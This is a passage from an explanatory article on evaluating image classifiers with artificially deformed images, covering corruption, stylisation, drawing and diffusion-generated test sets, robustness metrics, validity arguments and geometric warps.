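# Artificially deformed images as a test of how image classifiers handle unfamiliar inputs

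## What a deformation test measures and what would make it valid

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "king penguin" or "cheeseburger". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from large numbers of labelled pictures. Developers judge them by accuracy, the share of test pictures they label correctly. Researchers also test classifiers on pictures altered by an algorithm, which may blur a photograph, repaint it in the style of an artwork, reduce it to a line drawing, rotate it or warp it. A change of this kind is called a synthetic deformation, and it should leave the correct label unchanged.

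Many papers treat accuracy on deformed images as a measure of robustness, meaning how well a model handles inputs unlike its training data. This interpretation is plausible, but it requires assumptions beyond the test itself, and those assumptions depend on what a researcher wants to conclude.

Most of this research uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from 2009. The most commonly used version comes from a competition and, as *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) records, has 1,000 classes and one label per picture. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) lists 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, and says the organisers keep the test labels on a server. In papers on robustness, "the ImageNet test set" therefore usually means the validation images. A model's standard accuracy is the share of these images for which its first guess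 matches the label.

A classifier's accuracy on a standard test set can estimate its accuracy on further pictures from the same distribution. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives sufficient conditions for this: the test images are independent of the model (nobody trained on them), they are independent draws from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. This argument does not cover pictures from other distributions.

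### Distribution shift

Write X for a picture and Y for its label. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data somebody tests it on. The variety that matters for deformed images has a name in statistics, covariate shift, and *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) writes it as two conditions:

P_test(X) ≠ P_train(X), and P_test(Y | X) = P_train(Y | X).

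A deformation test changes the pictures but not the rule that connects a picture with its label. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so a perfect labelling rule would also work on the cartoons. A trained network may mislabel them, because it fitted its rule to photographs and its training never penalised mistakes on cartoons.

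A picture is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a model if the model's training data contains few or no pictures of that kind. Whether a picture is OOD therefore depends on the model. A pencil sketch can be OOD for a network trained only on photographs but not for one trained on images gathered from across the web.

Unfamiliar regions of the picture space are also only one cause of failure. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a taxonomy that separates diversity shift, where the test data come from a region that training never reached, from correlation shift, where a misleading association in the training data weakens or reverses at test time. For example, if nearly all cows in a training set stand on grass, a network may use grass as evidence for "cow" and fail on a cow at the beach. Blurring the training photographs would not reveal this problem, because the cows would still be standing on grass.

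### Synthetic and natural shifts

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues divide test sets into natural shifts, which use only unmodified images, and synthetic shifts, which modify existing images specifically to test robustness. Their synthetic group consists of image corruptions (such as noise, blur, simulated fog and snow, and JPEG compression), a stylised version of ImageNet, and adversarial examples, which are images with small changes computed to fool a model. Pictures from an image generator fit this definition less neatly, but it makes sense to count them as synthetic too. *ODP-Bench* (2025) still uses this division, listing corrupted test sets under synthetic shifts and newly collected ones under real-world shifts.

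Five natural test sets recur in the evidence:

- ImageNetV2 is a reproduction of the ImageNet test set, which Recht and colleagues collected anew.
- ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet.
- ImageNet-A consists of pictures from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites, in 200 classes, that a widely used network called ResNet-50 got wrong.
- ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions (paintings, toys, tattoos, embroidery, origami and so on) of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.
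- ImageNet-Sketch does the same for sketches alone.

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are hard to place in the scheme. A cartoon penguin that somebody drew and posted on Flickr counts as natural because no researcher modified the file. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020), which introduced ImageNet-R, likewise calls its renditions naturally occurring. Yet the cartoon differs from a photograph of a penguin in its flat colours, heavy outlines and missing feathers, and a stylisation algorithm would change a photograph in much the same ways. The paper also describes the renditions as having textures and local image statistics unlike ImageNet's, and explains that ImageNet's annotators were instructed to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings".

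Later papers blur the distinction between deformed photographs and pictures made independently. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling* lists ImageNet-R as "stylized rendering", distinct from both natural images and synthetic corruptions. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and describes a cartoon penguin from ImageNet-R as a cartoon version of the ImageNet photograph beside it, although the two pictures have separate origins.

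Whether paintings count as a natural shift affects how results on ImageNet-R should be interpreted. Suppose a team trains a classifier on stylised photographs and its accuracy on ImageNet-R rises. If paintings are a natural shift, the team has evidence that training on artificial changes helps with natural ones. If the relevant fact about paintings is their style, the team has shown that training on one source of unusual style helps with another, which is much less surprising and is little evidence about foreign streets or odd camera angles. Taori and colleagues doubt that robustness to synthetic shifts generally transfers to natural ones. Hendrycks and colleagues contest this, and part of their disagreement is about how much weight to give ImageNet-R results. A test set's provenance is separate from the kind of change it contains, since ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R are both natural but only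 ImageNetV2 closely resembles ImageNet.

### Measures of robustness

Let acc₁(f) be the standard accuracy of a model f and acc₂(f) its accuracy on the shifted test set. The simplest measure is the accuracy drop:

drop(f) = acc₁(f) − acc₂(f).

Taori and colleagues use two imaginary models to show why the drop in accuracy and the plain shifted accuracy can rank models differently. Model A falls from 80% to 75%, and model B falls from 90% to 76%. B has the higher shifted accuracy, but A has the smaller drop, at 5 points compared with 14. The rankings differ because shifted accuracy depends on both how accurate a model is to begin with and how much of that accuracy it keeps. B starts 10 points ahead and loses 9 points more than A, so it finishes one point ahead.

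Neither ranking is satisfactory on its own. Ranking by shifted accuracy favors models that are more accurate in general. The drop in accuracy can make a poor model look robust. A program that guesses at random among 1,000 classes scores about 0.1% on any test set, so its accuracy doesn't drop.

Taori and colleagues therefore ask whether a model does better under shift than its standard accuracy would lead one to expect. They call this effective robustness:

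ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

The baseline β takes a standard accuracy and returns the shifted accuracy that an ordinary model of that quality reaches. It comes from a straight line fitted to 78 standard models, all trained on the usual ImageNet training set without any special attention to robustness. Both accuracies are first converted to the logit scale, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), on which a step from 98% to 99% is larger than a step from 50% to 51%. The fitted line is logit(β(x)) = a · logit(x) + b, where x is the standard accuracy, a is the slope and b is the intercept. An ordinary model falls close to this line, so its ρ is near zero.

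How we judge A and B now depends on β, which Taori and colleagues' example does not specify. Two invented baselines show the range of possible judgments. The steep one has a = 1 and b = −0.5, and the flat one has a = 0.05 and b = 1.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Accuracy under shift | 75% | 76% |
| Accuracy drop | 5 points | 14 points |
| Expected under the steep baseline | 70.8% | 84.5% |
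| Effective robustness, steep baseline | +4.2 points | −8.5 points |
| Expected under the flat baseline | 74.4% | 75.2% |
| Effective robustness, flat baseline | +0.6 points | +0.8 points |

A is clearly more robust under the steep baseline, and B is slightly more robust under the flat one. B wins only if the baseline rises by less than one point between 80% and 90% standard accuracy. A test set with such a flat baseline would be unusual, though flat stretches do exist. On ImageNet-A, for example, models weaker than the ResNet-50 used to select the images all score close to chance. Effective robustness gives the same ranking as shifted accuracy when β is completely flat, and the same ranking as the drop in accuracy when β rises point for point with standard accuracy. How steeply β rises for a given test set is determined from the data, and it can fall between these two cases or outside them.

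A drawback of effective robustness is that it is always relative to a population of models. Taori and colleagues caution that on other shifts the baseline may follow a different trend or depend on additional properties, such as the network's architecture.

A high ρ can also be worthless. An intervention, say a new training method, may raise ρ and lower both accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which compares the treated model f′ with the untreated model f it derives from:

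τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

Suppose an ordinary model on the steep baseline has 80% standard accuracy and 70.8% shifted accuracy, and the new method changes these to 70% and 66%. The baseline shifted accuracy for a model with 70% standard accuracy is 58.6%, so effective robustness is +7.4 points. But relative robustness is −4.8 points, because shifted accuracy fell from 70.8% to 66%, and a user who cares about the shifted pictures would be better off without the method. A useful intervention needs both numbers to be positive.

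All these measures assume that the two accuracies are comparable. Taori and colleagues compute standard accuracy on the classes in the shifted test set, and they choose natural test sets whose labels people have checked, so that an ideal classifier would show no substantial gap. Even then, part of a drop in accuracy can come from how the pictures were selected. Hendrycks and colleagues report that classifiers lose 11 to 14% in accuracy between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but they cite a re-analysis that puts the drop at 3.6% after correcting for statistical biases in how ImageNetV2 was constructed.

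### What a score can support

Freiesleben and Zezulka adopt an account of validity from psychologists, who have long studied what can be inferred from a test result. In this account, validity belongs to the inference drawn from a score, not to the test itself. A measurement M on a set of models F supports an inference I only when combined with assumptions A, written M(F) ∧ A → I. The researcher states the inference, specifies the conditions it needs, gathers evidence for and against them, and then narrows the inference to what the evidence supports.

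People tend to skip the last step. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) documents how ImageNet came to stand for visual recognition in general, and how commentators even cited better ImageNet scores as a sign of progress towards general-purpose AI. Scores on deformed images are easy to overinterpret in a similar way. People use them to support at least three different claims.

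The most modest claim is that a model tolerates this particular deformation at this strength. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics* (2025) describes such a test as one in which a clean image, a type of corruption and a severity from one to five together determine the test image. Since the experimenter controls type and severity, and can apply them to any sample of clean images, the ordinary statistical argument applies almost unchanged. It also requires label preservation, meaning that the deformed picture must still show the class it is scored for. If the blur is so heavy that nobody could find the penguin in a picture, we learn nothing about the model from a wrong answer, and the condition that P(Y | X) stays fixed has failed as well. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a test set of generated pictures, was filtered to remove images that no longer showed the intended class, and a user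 study then put the share of such images left at 1%. For a deformation of graded severity, the check has to be repeated at every level, because a picture that is legible at severity two may not be at severity five.

To support the much larger claim that a model tolerates unfamiliar input in general, a test must use deformations that preserve the label and are also new to the model. Otherwise it measures how well the model handles deformations it has practised on. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) covers 53 studies, 18 of which included corruptions in training. In 10 of these, the test corruptions appeared to match those used in training, which the reviewers consider an unfair assessment. Even when no corruptions are deliberately added to the training data, a large photograph collection may well contain some blurred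 or foggy pictures.

To support the general claim, a test must also cover the relevant domain. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey about tests of language models, uses the established term content validity for this requirement and notes that a test can give consistent scores while systematically under-covering what it is supposed to measure. For deformed images, the domain would be all the ways in which pictures can differ from a training set. No one has a list of these, let alone a distribution to sample from, so the statistical argument that works for a single deformation does not apply. A researcher can at best show that a model handles several quite different kinds of change and limit the conclusion to those. Here too, there is little evidence. Drenkow and colleagues count 25 cases in which researchers tested a method only on sensor effects such as noise, compared with 9 for environmental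 effects such as rain or lighting, 7 for rendering effects such as compression, and 13 for a combination of all these.

Finally, a deformation test may be used to predict whether a model will do well under a specific real condition, such as on photographs from a camera with a dirty lens. This claim is narrower than the general one and often more useful. It depends on predictive validity, the degree to which the test score forecasts performance under the real condition. The test doesn't need to cover other kinds of change, and in a sense the deformations don't need to be new to the model. If training on artificial blur also helps with real blur, the user has no reason to object to that training. Visual resemblance between the artificial and real conditions is a reason to hope for predictive validity, but only a comparison of results can establish it. That comparison requires labelled pictures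 taken under the real condition, and people usually resort to deformations because such pictures are scarce.

### Corruptions as rare events

Drenkow and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed largely lacked formal definitions of robustness. As a starting point, they offer a causal model of how images are produced, which may help identify the deformations that predict performance on real images. In this model, the task separates the objects of interest from their environment, which includes weather, lighting and anything else that distracts from or covers them. A sensor with its own noise, lens and position captures the scene. A renderer may then compress the image, reduce its range of colours, stylise it or leave it unchanged. The task and the finished image determine the label.

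In this model, robustness concerns pictures for which the environment, the sensor or the renderer takes a value whose probability is below some small threshold δ. Dense fog on a street is an example. A training set of ordinary size will contain few such pictures, and errors on them barely change average accuracy. A robustness test makes the rare value common by replacing the true distribution of weather, p(E), with a chosen one, p*(E), in which fog is frequent, while leaving the rest of the process unchanged. In causal inference, this is called a soft intervention.

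Drenkow and colleagues reserve "distribution shift" for a change in the process that produces the images, as when a classifier of street signs moves to a country with different signs and a different language. They don't count a test on foggy street pictures as a shift, because the process always allowed for fog and the test only samples its rare cases. The same test set would be a shift if one had assumed a process in which fog never occurs. Their causal account is compatible in practice with the definition of covariate shift, because under both a foggy test set has a different P(X) from the training set. Unlike that definition, however, the causal account also requires that an altered picture correspond to something the real process produces, if only rarely.

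Judging by the review, researchers seldom check this. Drenkow and colleagues write that the studies map their corruptions to the tails of real data "loosely, if at all", and that the true likelihood of a corruption is often unknown or unexamined. The usual summary scores weight all types and severities of corruption equally, although snow is common in some places and very rare in Egypt or Florida. *Control+Shift* (2024) similarly criticizes some synthetic test sets for including changes that nobody would expect in deployment.

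Another difficulty is that a filter alters a finished image, although Drenkow and colleagues treat the usual filters as direct interventions on the environment, the sensor or the renderer. Real fog is there before the picture is taken, so the camera may respond with a longer exposure and more noise, and people take different photographs in fog than in sunshine. A fog filter reproduces these effects only if its designer included them. Collected paintings differ from stylised photographs for the same reason. Drenkow and colleagues place sketching and cartoon filters with the renderer, at the end of the process, but a painter decides at the beginning what to show, from which side and what to leave out. A painting and a stylised photograph can therefore share a style and still differ in pose, background and choice of detail.

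A crude filter may still be a good enough stand-in for the real condition, but a careful tester would have to estimate how often that condition occurs and state any assumptions about how the images are produced. Drenkow and colleagues suggest making the estimate from image metadata or proxy measurements of image quality. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024) starts from an explicit causal graph of the application, with factors such as time of day, weather, exposure and compression, so that others can at least see and dispute those assumptions.

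## How the test images are made by filters, style transfer and drawing

### Filters

The best-known set of filtered photographs is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 corruptions to each ImageNet validation image, at five severities. That gives 75 altered copies of every photograph, or 3.75 million pictures. The corruptions come in four groups:

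- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise, which all scatter wrong values over the pixels in different ways.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic deformation (which stretches or shrinks small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each filter imitates something that happens to real photographs, such as the Gaussian noise that appears in low light or the motion blur from a moving camera. Hendrycks and Dietterich added randomness where they could, so the fog differs from one photograph to the next. The imitation is loose, though. The fog filter, for example, lays a random cloudy pattern over the whole picture, whereas real fog hides distant things more than near ones.

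Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the severities as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing". The finished images are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise, for example, also has a little JPEG damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on the 15 corruptions, and they supply four others for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

To score a model f on a corruption c, one adds up its error rates E at the five severities s and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a neural network from 2012:

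CE_c(f) = Σ_s E_s,c(f) / Σ_s E_s,c(AlexNet).

This is the corruption error. Papers usually multiply it by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 on every corruption. Lower scores are better. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE.

On JPEG-compressed images, AlexNet's error averages 60.7% over the five severities, which makes a sum of 303.5. SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small, averages about 81.3%, a sum of about 407. Dividing 407 by 303.5 gives 1.34, or a corruption error of 134. A value above 100 means the model makes more errors than AlexNet on that corruption. SqueezeNet does worse here even though it is slightly better than AlexNet on undamaged photographs, with an error of 41.8% against 43.5%.

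Hendrycks and Dietterich calculate a model's corruption error by dividing its error on each corruption by AlexNet's, because some corruptions are harder than others. But the division also gives more weight to progress on the corruptions that AlexNet, an old network, already handled best. AlexNet gets 92.3% of pictures with impulse noise wrong and 56.5% of those with changed brightness. A model that cuts its error by five percentage points therefore lowers its corruption error by 5.4 points on impulse noise and by 8.8 on brightness.

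Hendrycks and Dietterich offer a second measure, which subtracts each model's error on clean images before dividing:

Relative CE_c(f) = Σ_s (E_s,c(f) − E_clean(f)) / Σ_s (E_s,c(AlexNet) − E_clean(AlexNet)).

For SqueezeNet on JPEG images this is 100 × (81.3 − 41.8) / (60.7 − 43.5), or about 230. ResNet-50 scores 77 on JPEG compression by the first measure and 132 by the second. It makes fewer errors than AlexNet on compressed pictures, but compression raises its error rate more, by about 23 percentage points compared with 17 for AlexNet. Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50's scores are 76.7 and 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet on corrupted images came mostly from better general accuracy.

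### Style transfer

Style transfer combines the layout of one picture with the surface appearance of another, so that a photograph of a lemur comes out looking like a painting. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used it to make Stylized-ImageNet for their paper *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*.

Their method was AdaIN (adaptive instance normalisation), which Huang and Belongie had published in 2017. A trained network first converts each picture into a stack of maps, called channels. Each channel records how strongly some local pattern, such as a fine diagonal stripe, occurs at each place in the picture. AdaIN then takes a channel x from the photograph and the matching channel y from the painting, and gives x the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of y:

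AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y).

A second network turns the adjusted channels back into a picture.

The layout survives because the formula adjusts each pattern in the same way at every position. If the stripe pattern is stronger on the lemur's tail than on the leaves behind it, it stays stronger there. The formula changes how strong and how variable each pattern is across the whole picture, and those statistics largely determine texture and colour. A coefficient between 0 and 1 controls how far the channels move towards the painting. Geirhos and colleagues set it to 1, which gives the full effect.

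Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to repaint every picture in ImageNet once, each in the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434. Because the painting is unrelated to the picture's class, its texture carries no information about the label. An older, iterative form of style transfer would have taken too long on all of ImageNet, so they used it only for a small set of pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another.

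Geirhos and colleagues also used BagNets to check that the procedure removes the original texture. These networks process a picture only as small separate patches, so they cannot recognise an overall shape. The scores below are top-5 accuracies, which count an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five highest-ranked labels.

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
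|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (whole picture) | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33 × 33 pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17 × 17 pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9 × 9 pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

Small patches are enough to classify ordinary photographs fairly well, but they are nearly useless for stylised ones. The table also gives some evidence on whether stylised pictures keep their labels. A ResNet-50 trained only on ordinary photographs reaches 16.4% on the stylised pictures, while the same architecture trained on stylised pictures reaches 79.0%, so most of the first network's errors can't be due to missing information. This is weaker evidence than a check by people, because a network may learn from traces that no person would notice. It also doesn't show how many of the pictures the second network gets wrong are unrecognisable.

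Stylisation also adds new texture to the pictures. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that the paintings add too much fine detail, which might explain why networks trained on the stylised set do worse on blurred images. A low score on Stylized-ImageNet may reflect the loss of the original texture, a distracting new one, or both.

### Collected and generated drawings

Researchers can collect existing drawings or convert photographs into them. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) collected existing drawings for ImageNet-Sketch, which they introduced in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* to test a training method that discourages a network from relying on small local patterns. Like the ImageNet validation set, ImageNet-Sketch has 50 pictures for each of the 1,000 classes.

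The ImageNet-Sketch pictures come from Google Images, according to the repository *ImageNet Sketch* (2019). The search for each class used "sketch of" followed by the class name, was restricted to black-and-white pictures, and took 100 results. Irrelevant pictures and those of similar but different classes were then deleted by hand. Classes with fewer than 50 pictures left were filled up with flipped and rotated copies. So although people count ImageNet-Sketch as a natural shift, some of its pictures are synthetic deformations of others. AlexNet's accuracy on it is 12.0%.

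Hendrycks and colleagues searched more broadly for ImageNet-R images, mainly on Flickr, combining class names with kinds of rendition such as "cartoon", "graffiti", "sculpture" and "video game". Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk selected the pictures that showed the named class, such as a lighthouse for the query "lighthouse cartoon". Graduate students then checked every picture for a wrong label or more than one applicable label.

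ImageNet-R also contains line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch. Before adding them, Hendrycks and colleagues removed mirrored duplicates, completely black images and a "pirate ship" class that Wang and colleagues had collected incorrectly. The single round of cleaning had apparently missed these errors. Because the two test sets overlap, good results on both are not fully independent evidence.

Salvador and Oberman (2022) generated their drawings instead, because collecting pictures for so many classes is laborious and expensive. In *ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing* they follow the example of ImageNet-C and convert existing ImageNet pictures. For the cartoons they used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces cartoons while another learns to tell them from real ones. For the drawings, which resemble work in coloured pencil, they used a simpler image-processing method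 from 2012 that combines pencil strokes with shading. Salvador and Oberman tested eight networks, five of which appear here:

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-Cartoon | ImageNet-Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 39.1% | 15.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 54.0% | 23.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 57.1% | 27.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 69.0% | 46.9% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.3% | 69.0% | 44.6% |

The drop in accuracy depends heavily on the algorithm used to make the images. ResNet-50 loses 22 points on cartoons and 52 on pencil drawings, though both sets are made from the same photographs and both count as a change to a drawn style. We can't tell from these accuracies how much of the larger loss is due to pictures in which the pencil strokes have obscured the object.

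Converting photographs has a clear advantage over collecting sketches, because every generated cartoon has a source photograph with the same object, pose and background. Any difference in a model's predictions between the two must therefore come from the conversion. Collected sketches have no matching photographs, so some of the errors on them may have causes other than the sketching.

*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) gives an idea of how large that part can be. It adapts a collection called DomainNet for ImageNet models and keeps its styles apart, which ImageNet-R does not. On "Real", the group closest to ordinary ImageNet pictures, a strong network had an error of 29.2%, compared with 11.6% on ImageNet itself. This increase of almost 18 points occurred without a change to a drawn style, presumably because the pictures and their labels came from elsewhere. The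 figure for ImageNet-R may well be smaller, given its two rounds of checking, but there's no reason to assume it is zero.

### Image generators

A filter can add white specks to a photograph of a jeep, but covering the jeep in snow is easier with an image generator. *CNS-Bench* uses Stable Diffusion 2.0, a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each step, guided by a text. *CNS-Bench* varies the amount of snow continuously, whereas earlier test sets of this kind compared pictures with and without snow.

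The first step is to generate ordinary pictures that resemble ImageNet's. A plain prompt such as "a picture of a jeep" doesn't do this well, so CNS-Bench used textual inversion, which learns a new artificial "word" for each class from ImageNet's pictures of it. With these words, ResNet-50's accuracy on generated pictures rose from 68% to 74%. The FID score, a statistical distance between two collections of images, fell from 33.8 to 27.1, but a gap between the generated pictures and real ImageNet pictures remains.

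The team then trained what they call a slider for each combination of class and shift. A slider is a small set of additional weights, known as a LoRA adapter, that changes the weights θ of the diffusion model:

θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA.

Training adjusts θ_LoRA so that it moves pictures of "jeep" towards pictures of "jeep in heavy snow". When the scale s is 0, the model is unchanged, and as s rises the snow should get heavier. Starting from the same random noise each time produces a series of pictures of roughly the same scene. The team switched the slider on only for the last 75% of the steps, because changes in the early steps alter the structure of the picture.

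Eight of the 14 shifts are styles, most of them familiar from ImageNet-R: cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo. The other six are heavy snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm. With 100 classes, this required 1,400 sliders, which took about 2,000 GPU hours to train. The team then generated 50 series of images for each slider at six scales from 0 to 2.5, for a total of 420,000 images. An automatic filter reduced these to the 192,168 in the published set.

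The filter uses four scores to flag pictures that no longer show their class. Two scores come from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and measure how well the picture fits, for example, "a picture of a jeep" and "a picture of a jeep in heavy snow". The other two measure its similarity to the unshifted picture from the same series, one using CLIP and the other using DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. A picture fails if at least two of the four scores are too low. The team avoided using networks trained on ImageNet in the filter because they wanted to test models of that kind.

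They evaluated more than 40 classifiers and found that the models' ranking can depend on how strong the shift is. With the painting style, a standard vision transformer (ViT) lost less accuracy than the models it was compared with at low strengths and more at high ones. With the cartoon style, the ranking stayed the same at every strength. The ranking also changed with strength when they applied a filter, ImageNet-C's contrast corruption, at seven levels.

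The continuous scale also shows where a model first fails on a given series. These first failures accumulated gradually with snow as the scale rose, but many came suddenly at about 1.5 with the cartoon style.

### Errors of the generator and the filter

A slider does not always produce the shift it is named after. In a user study, people could clearly identify the shift in 24% of pictures at scale 1.0, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2.0 and 84% at 2.5. So most pictures at scale 1.0 show no obvious snow or brushwork, and it isn't surprising that ResNet-50's accuracy there is 89%, compared with 91% at scale 0. A higher setting also doesn't always give a stronger shift. Moving the slider up by 0.5 increased the shift's strength, as measured by CLIP, in 73% of cases.

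At high scales, the generator often fails to preserve the object. The team had people label the difficult pictures in a sample of snow and cartoon series that all started from a recognisable picture. At scale 1.0, 98% still counted as clear examples of their class, compared with 84% at 2.0 and 71% at 2.5.

On the labelled pictures, the filter removed 88% of those that had lost their class, but also 12% of the good ones. A simpler filter based on CLIP alone removed 90% of those that had lost their class, but also 36% of the good ones. The good pictures that a filter removes tend to be those in which the class is hard to see. Removing them makes classifiers look more robust, and the team found a smaller loss of accuracy with the simpler filter than with the human labels.

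Selecting whole series adds to this effect. The team evaluated models only on series in which the picture passed the filter at every scale, so if a jeep became unrecognisable at 2.5, the team also dropped its pictures at 0.5 and 1.0. The remaining series show only objects that stayed recognisable at the strongest shift.

The test uses CLIP and DINOv2 to choose which pictures to keep, and networks from both families are among the classifiers tested, so the filter may also favor them. A picture that CLIP scores as unlike a jeep is less likely to be kept, and CLIP would probably have misclassified it. In the published results, the ten models with the lowest relative corruption errors all come from these two families. Both families learned from much larger collections of images than ImageNet, which could explain their lead even without the filter. Filtering with unrelated networks, or with people,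 would show how much the choice of filter matters.

The generator can also make unintended changes to an image. *CNS-Bench* acknowledges that, because of biases in CLIP's training data, a failure can't always be attributed to the intended shift. Suppose that most web photographs of dogs in snow show huskies. A snow slider might then make a collie look a little more like a husky, and if a classifier labelled it "husky", the snow would seem to have caused the error.

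The team compared their generated weather with real weather in OOD-CV, a collection of photographs of ten kinds of object. They trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's ordinary pictures and tested it on both. Its accuracy on generated weather stayed at about 95% up to scale 1.5 and then fell, most in fog, but never as low as the 68.4% it scored on the real photographs. The team suggest that the real photographs also differ from the training pictures in other ways, such as image quality and size, and they show examples of objects that are cut off or partly hidden. That is plausible, but the results would be the same if the generated weather were too mild. The set of real photographs was also small, with 500 images and only 24 of fog.

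### Choices made before any model is tested

Two people could test the same classifiers on deformed images without making mistakes and still recommend different classifiers, because they designed their tests differently.

The choice of deformations favours some models over others. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur, but no rotation, translation or occlusion (objects partly hidden behind something). Noise and blur are therefore seven of the fifteen deformations averaged in the mean corruption error. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's results, VGG-19, an older network, has a corruption error of 75 on fog compared with 78 for ResNet-18, but 102 on pixelation compared with 80. A test of fog alone would favour VGG-19, while the full average favours ResNet-18. When they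 ran a noise-removal program on the images before classification, ResNet-50's mean corruption error rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They think the program blurred fine details in the other pictures, which outweighed the benefit on noisy ones. A test with only noise might have shown an improvement.

Severity and averaging can reverse a ranking as well. *CNS-Bench* gives these accuracies for a CLIP model and for ConvNeXt-B, a network trained on ImageNet:

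| Scale | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 87% | 88% | 88% | 87% | 86% | 81% | 86% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% | 89% |

ConvNeXt-B does better than CLIP up to scale 1.5 and on average, but CLIP does better at 2.0 and 2.5. Stopping at 1.5 would have hidden this reversal, and adding a scale of 3.0 might have narrowed the gap in the average. The two summary measures also rank the models differently. With AlexNet set to 100, ConvNeXt-B has the lower corruption error (36 compared with 42), but CLIP has the lower relative corruption error (23 compared with 69). *CNS-Bench* recommends reporting accuracy at each scale, which at least lets readers weight the scales themselves.

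The mean corruption error weights all fifteen types of corruption equally, although Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness weights each type by how often it occurs in the real world.

The choice of classes also has a large effect on error rates. Hendrycks and colleagues limited ImageNet-R to 200 classes partly because renditions of a strawberry are easier to find than renditions of a radiator. They also wanted any misclassification to be glaring, and to avoid asking annotators to tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier. These are good reasons, but limiting the classes this way makes the task easier. ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary photographs in these 200 classes, compared with 23.9% in all 1,000. Its 63.9% error on ImageNet-R therefore can't be compared directly with an error on ImageNet-Sketch, which covers every class.

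A test's permitted answers can include classes that none of its pictures show. The pictures in CNS-Bench cover 100 classes, but models choose from all 1,000, and one of the other 900 is "comic book". CNS-Bench suggests that having this option may be why so many models fail suddenly on cartoons. If a model answers "comic book" for a cartoon of a golden retriever, the answer is counted as an error, even though it describes the picture fairly. With only the 100 classes to choose from, the model might have answered "golden retriever".

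## Tests that rotate, shift, bend and re-pose objects

Geometric deformations move an object's colours and textures without changing them, whereas noise and style transfer change the object's surface but leave its parts roughly in place. Tests commonly use four kinds of geometric deformation, which differ in how much of the original picture they preserve.

A rotation or shift in the image plane moves the whole picture rigidly. Some pixels leave the frame, and researchers usually fill the empty strip or corners with black. Most pixels land between grid positions, so the program interpolates, which slightly softens fine detail. The object otherwise stays intact unless part of it leaves the frame. A person could still name almost any object in a photograph tilted by 30 degrees. The exceptions are classes that depend on orientation, such as the digits 6 and 9 when turned upside down.

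Elastic warping, one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, displaces small regions of an image by different amounts. If the displacements vary smoothly enough, the warp is a diffeomorphism, meaning that it does not tear or fold the image and a second smooth warp could reverse it. The image then loses no information except through interpolation. The correct label can still change, since a smooth warp could bend a straight sword into a sickle. People would hardly notice a weak warp, but they may not recognise the object after a strong one.

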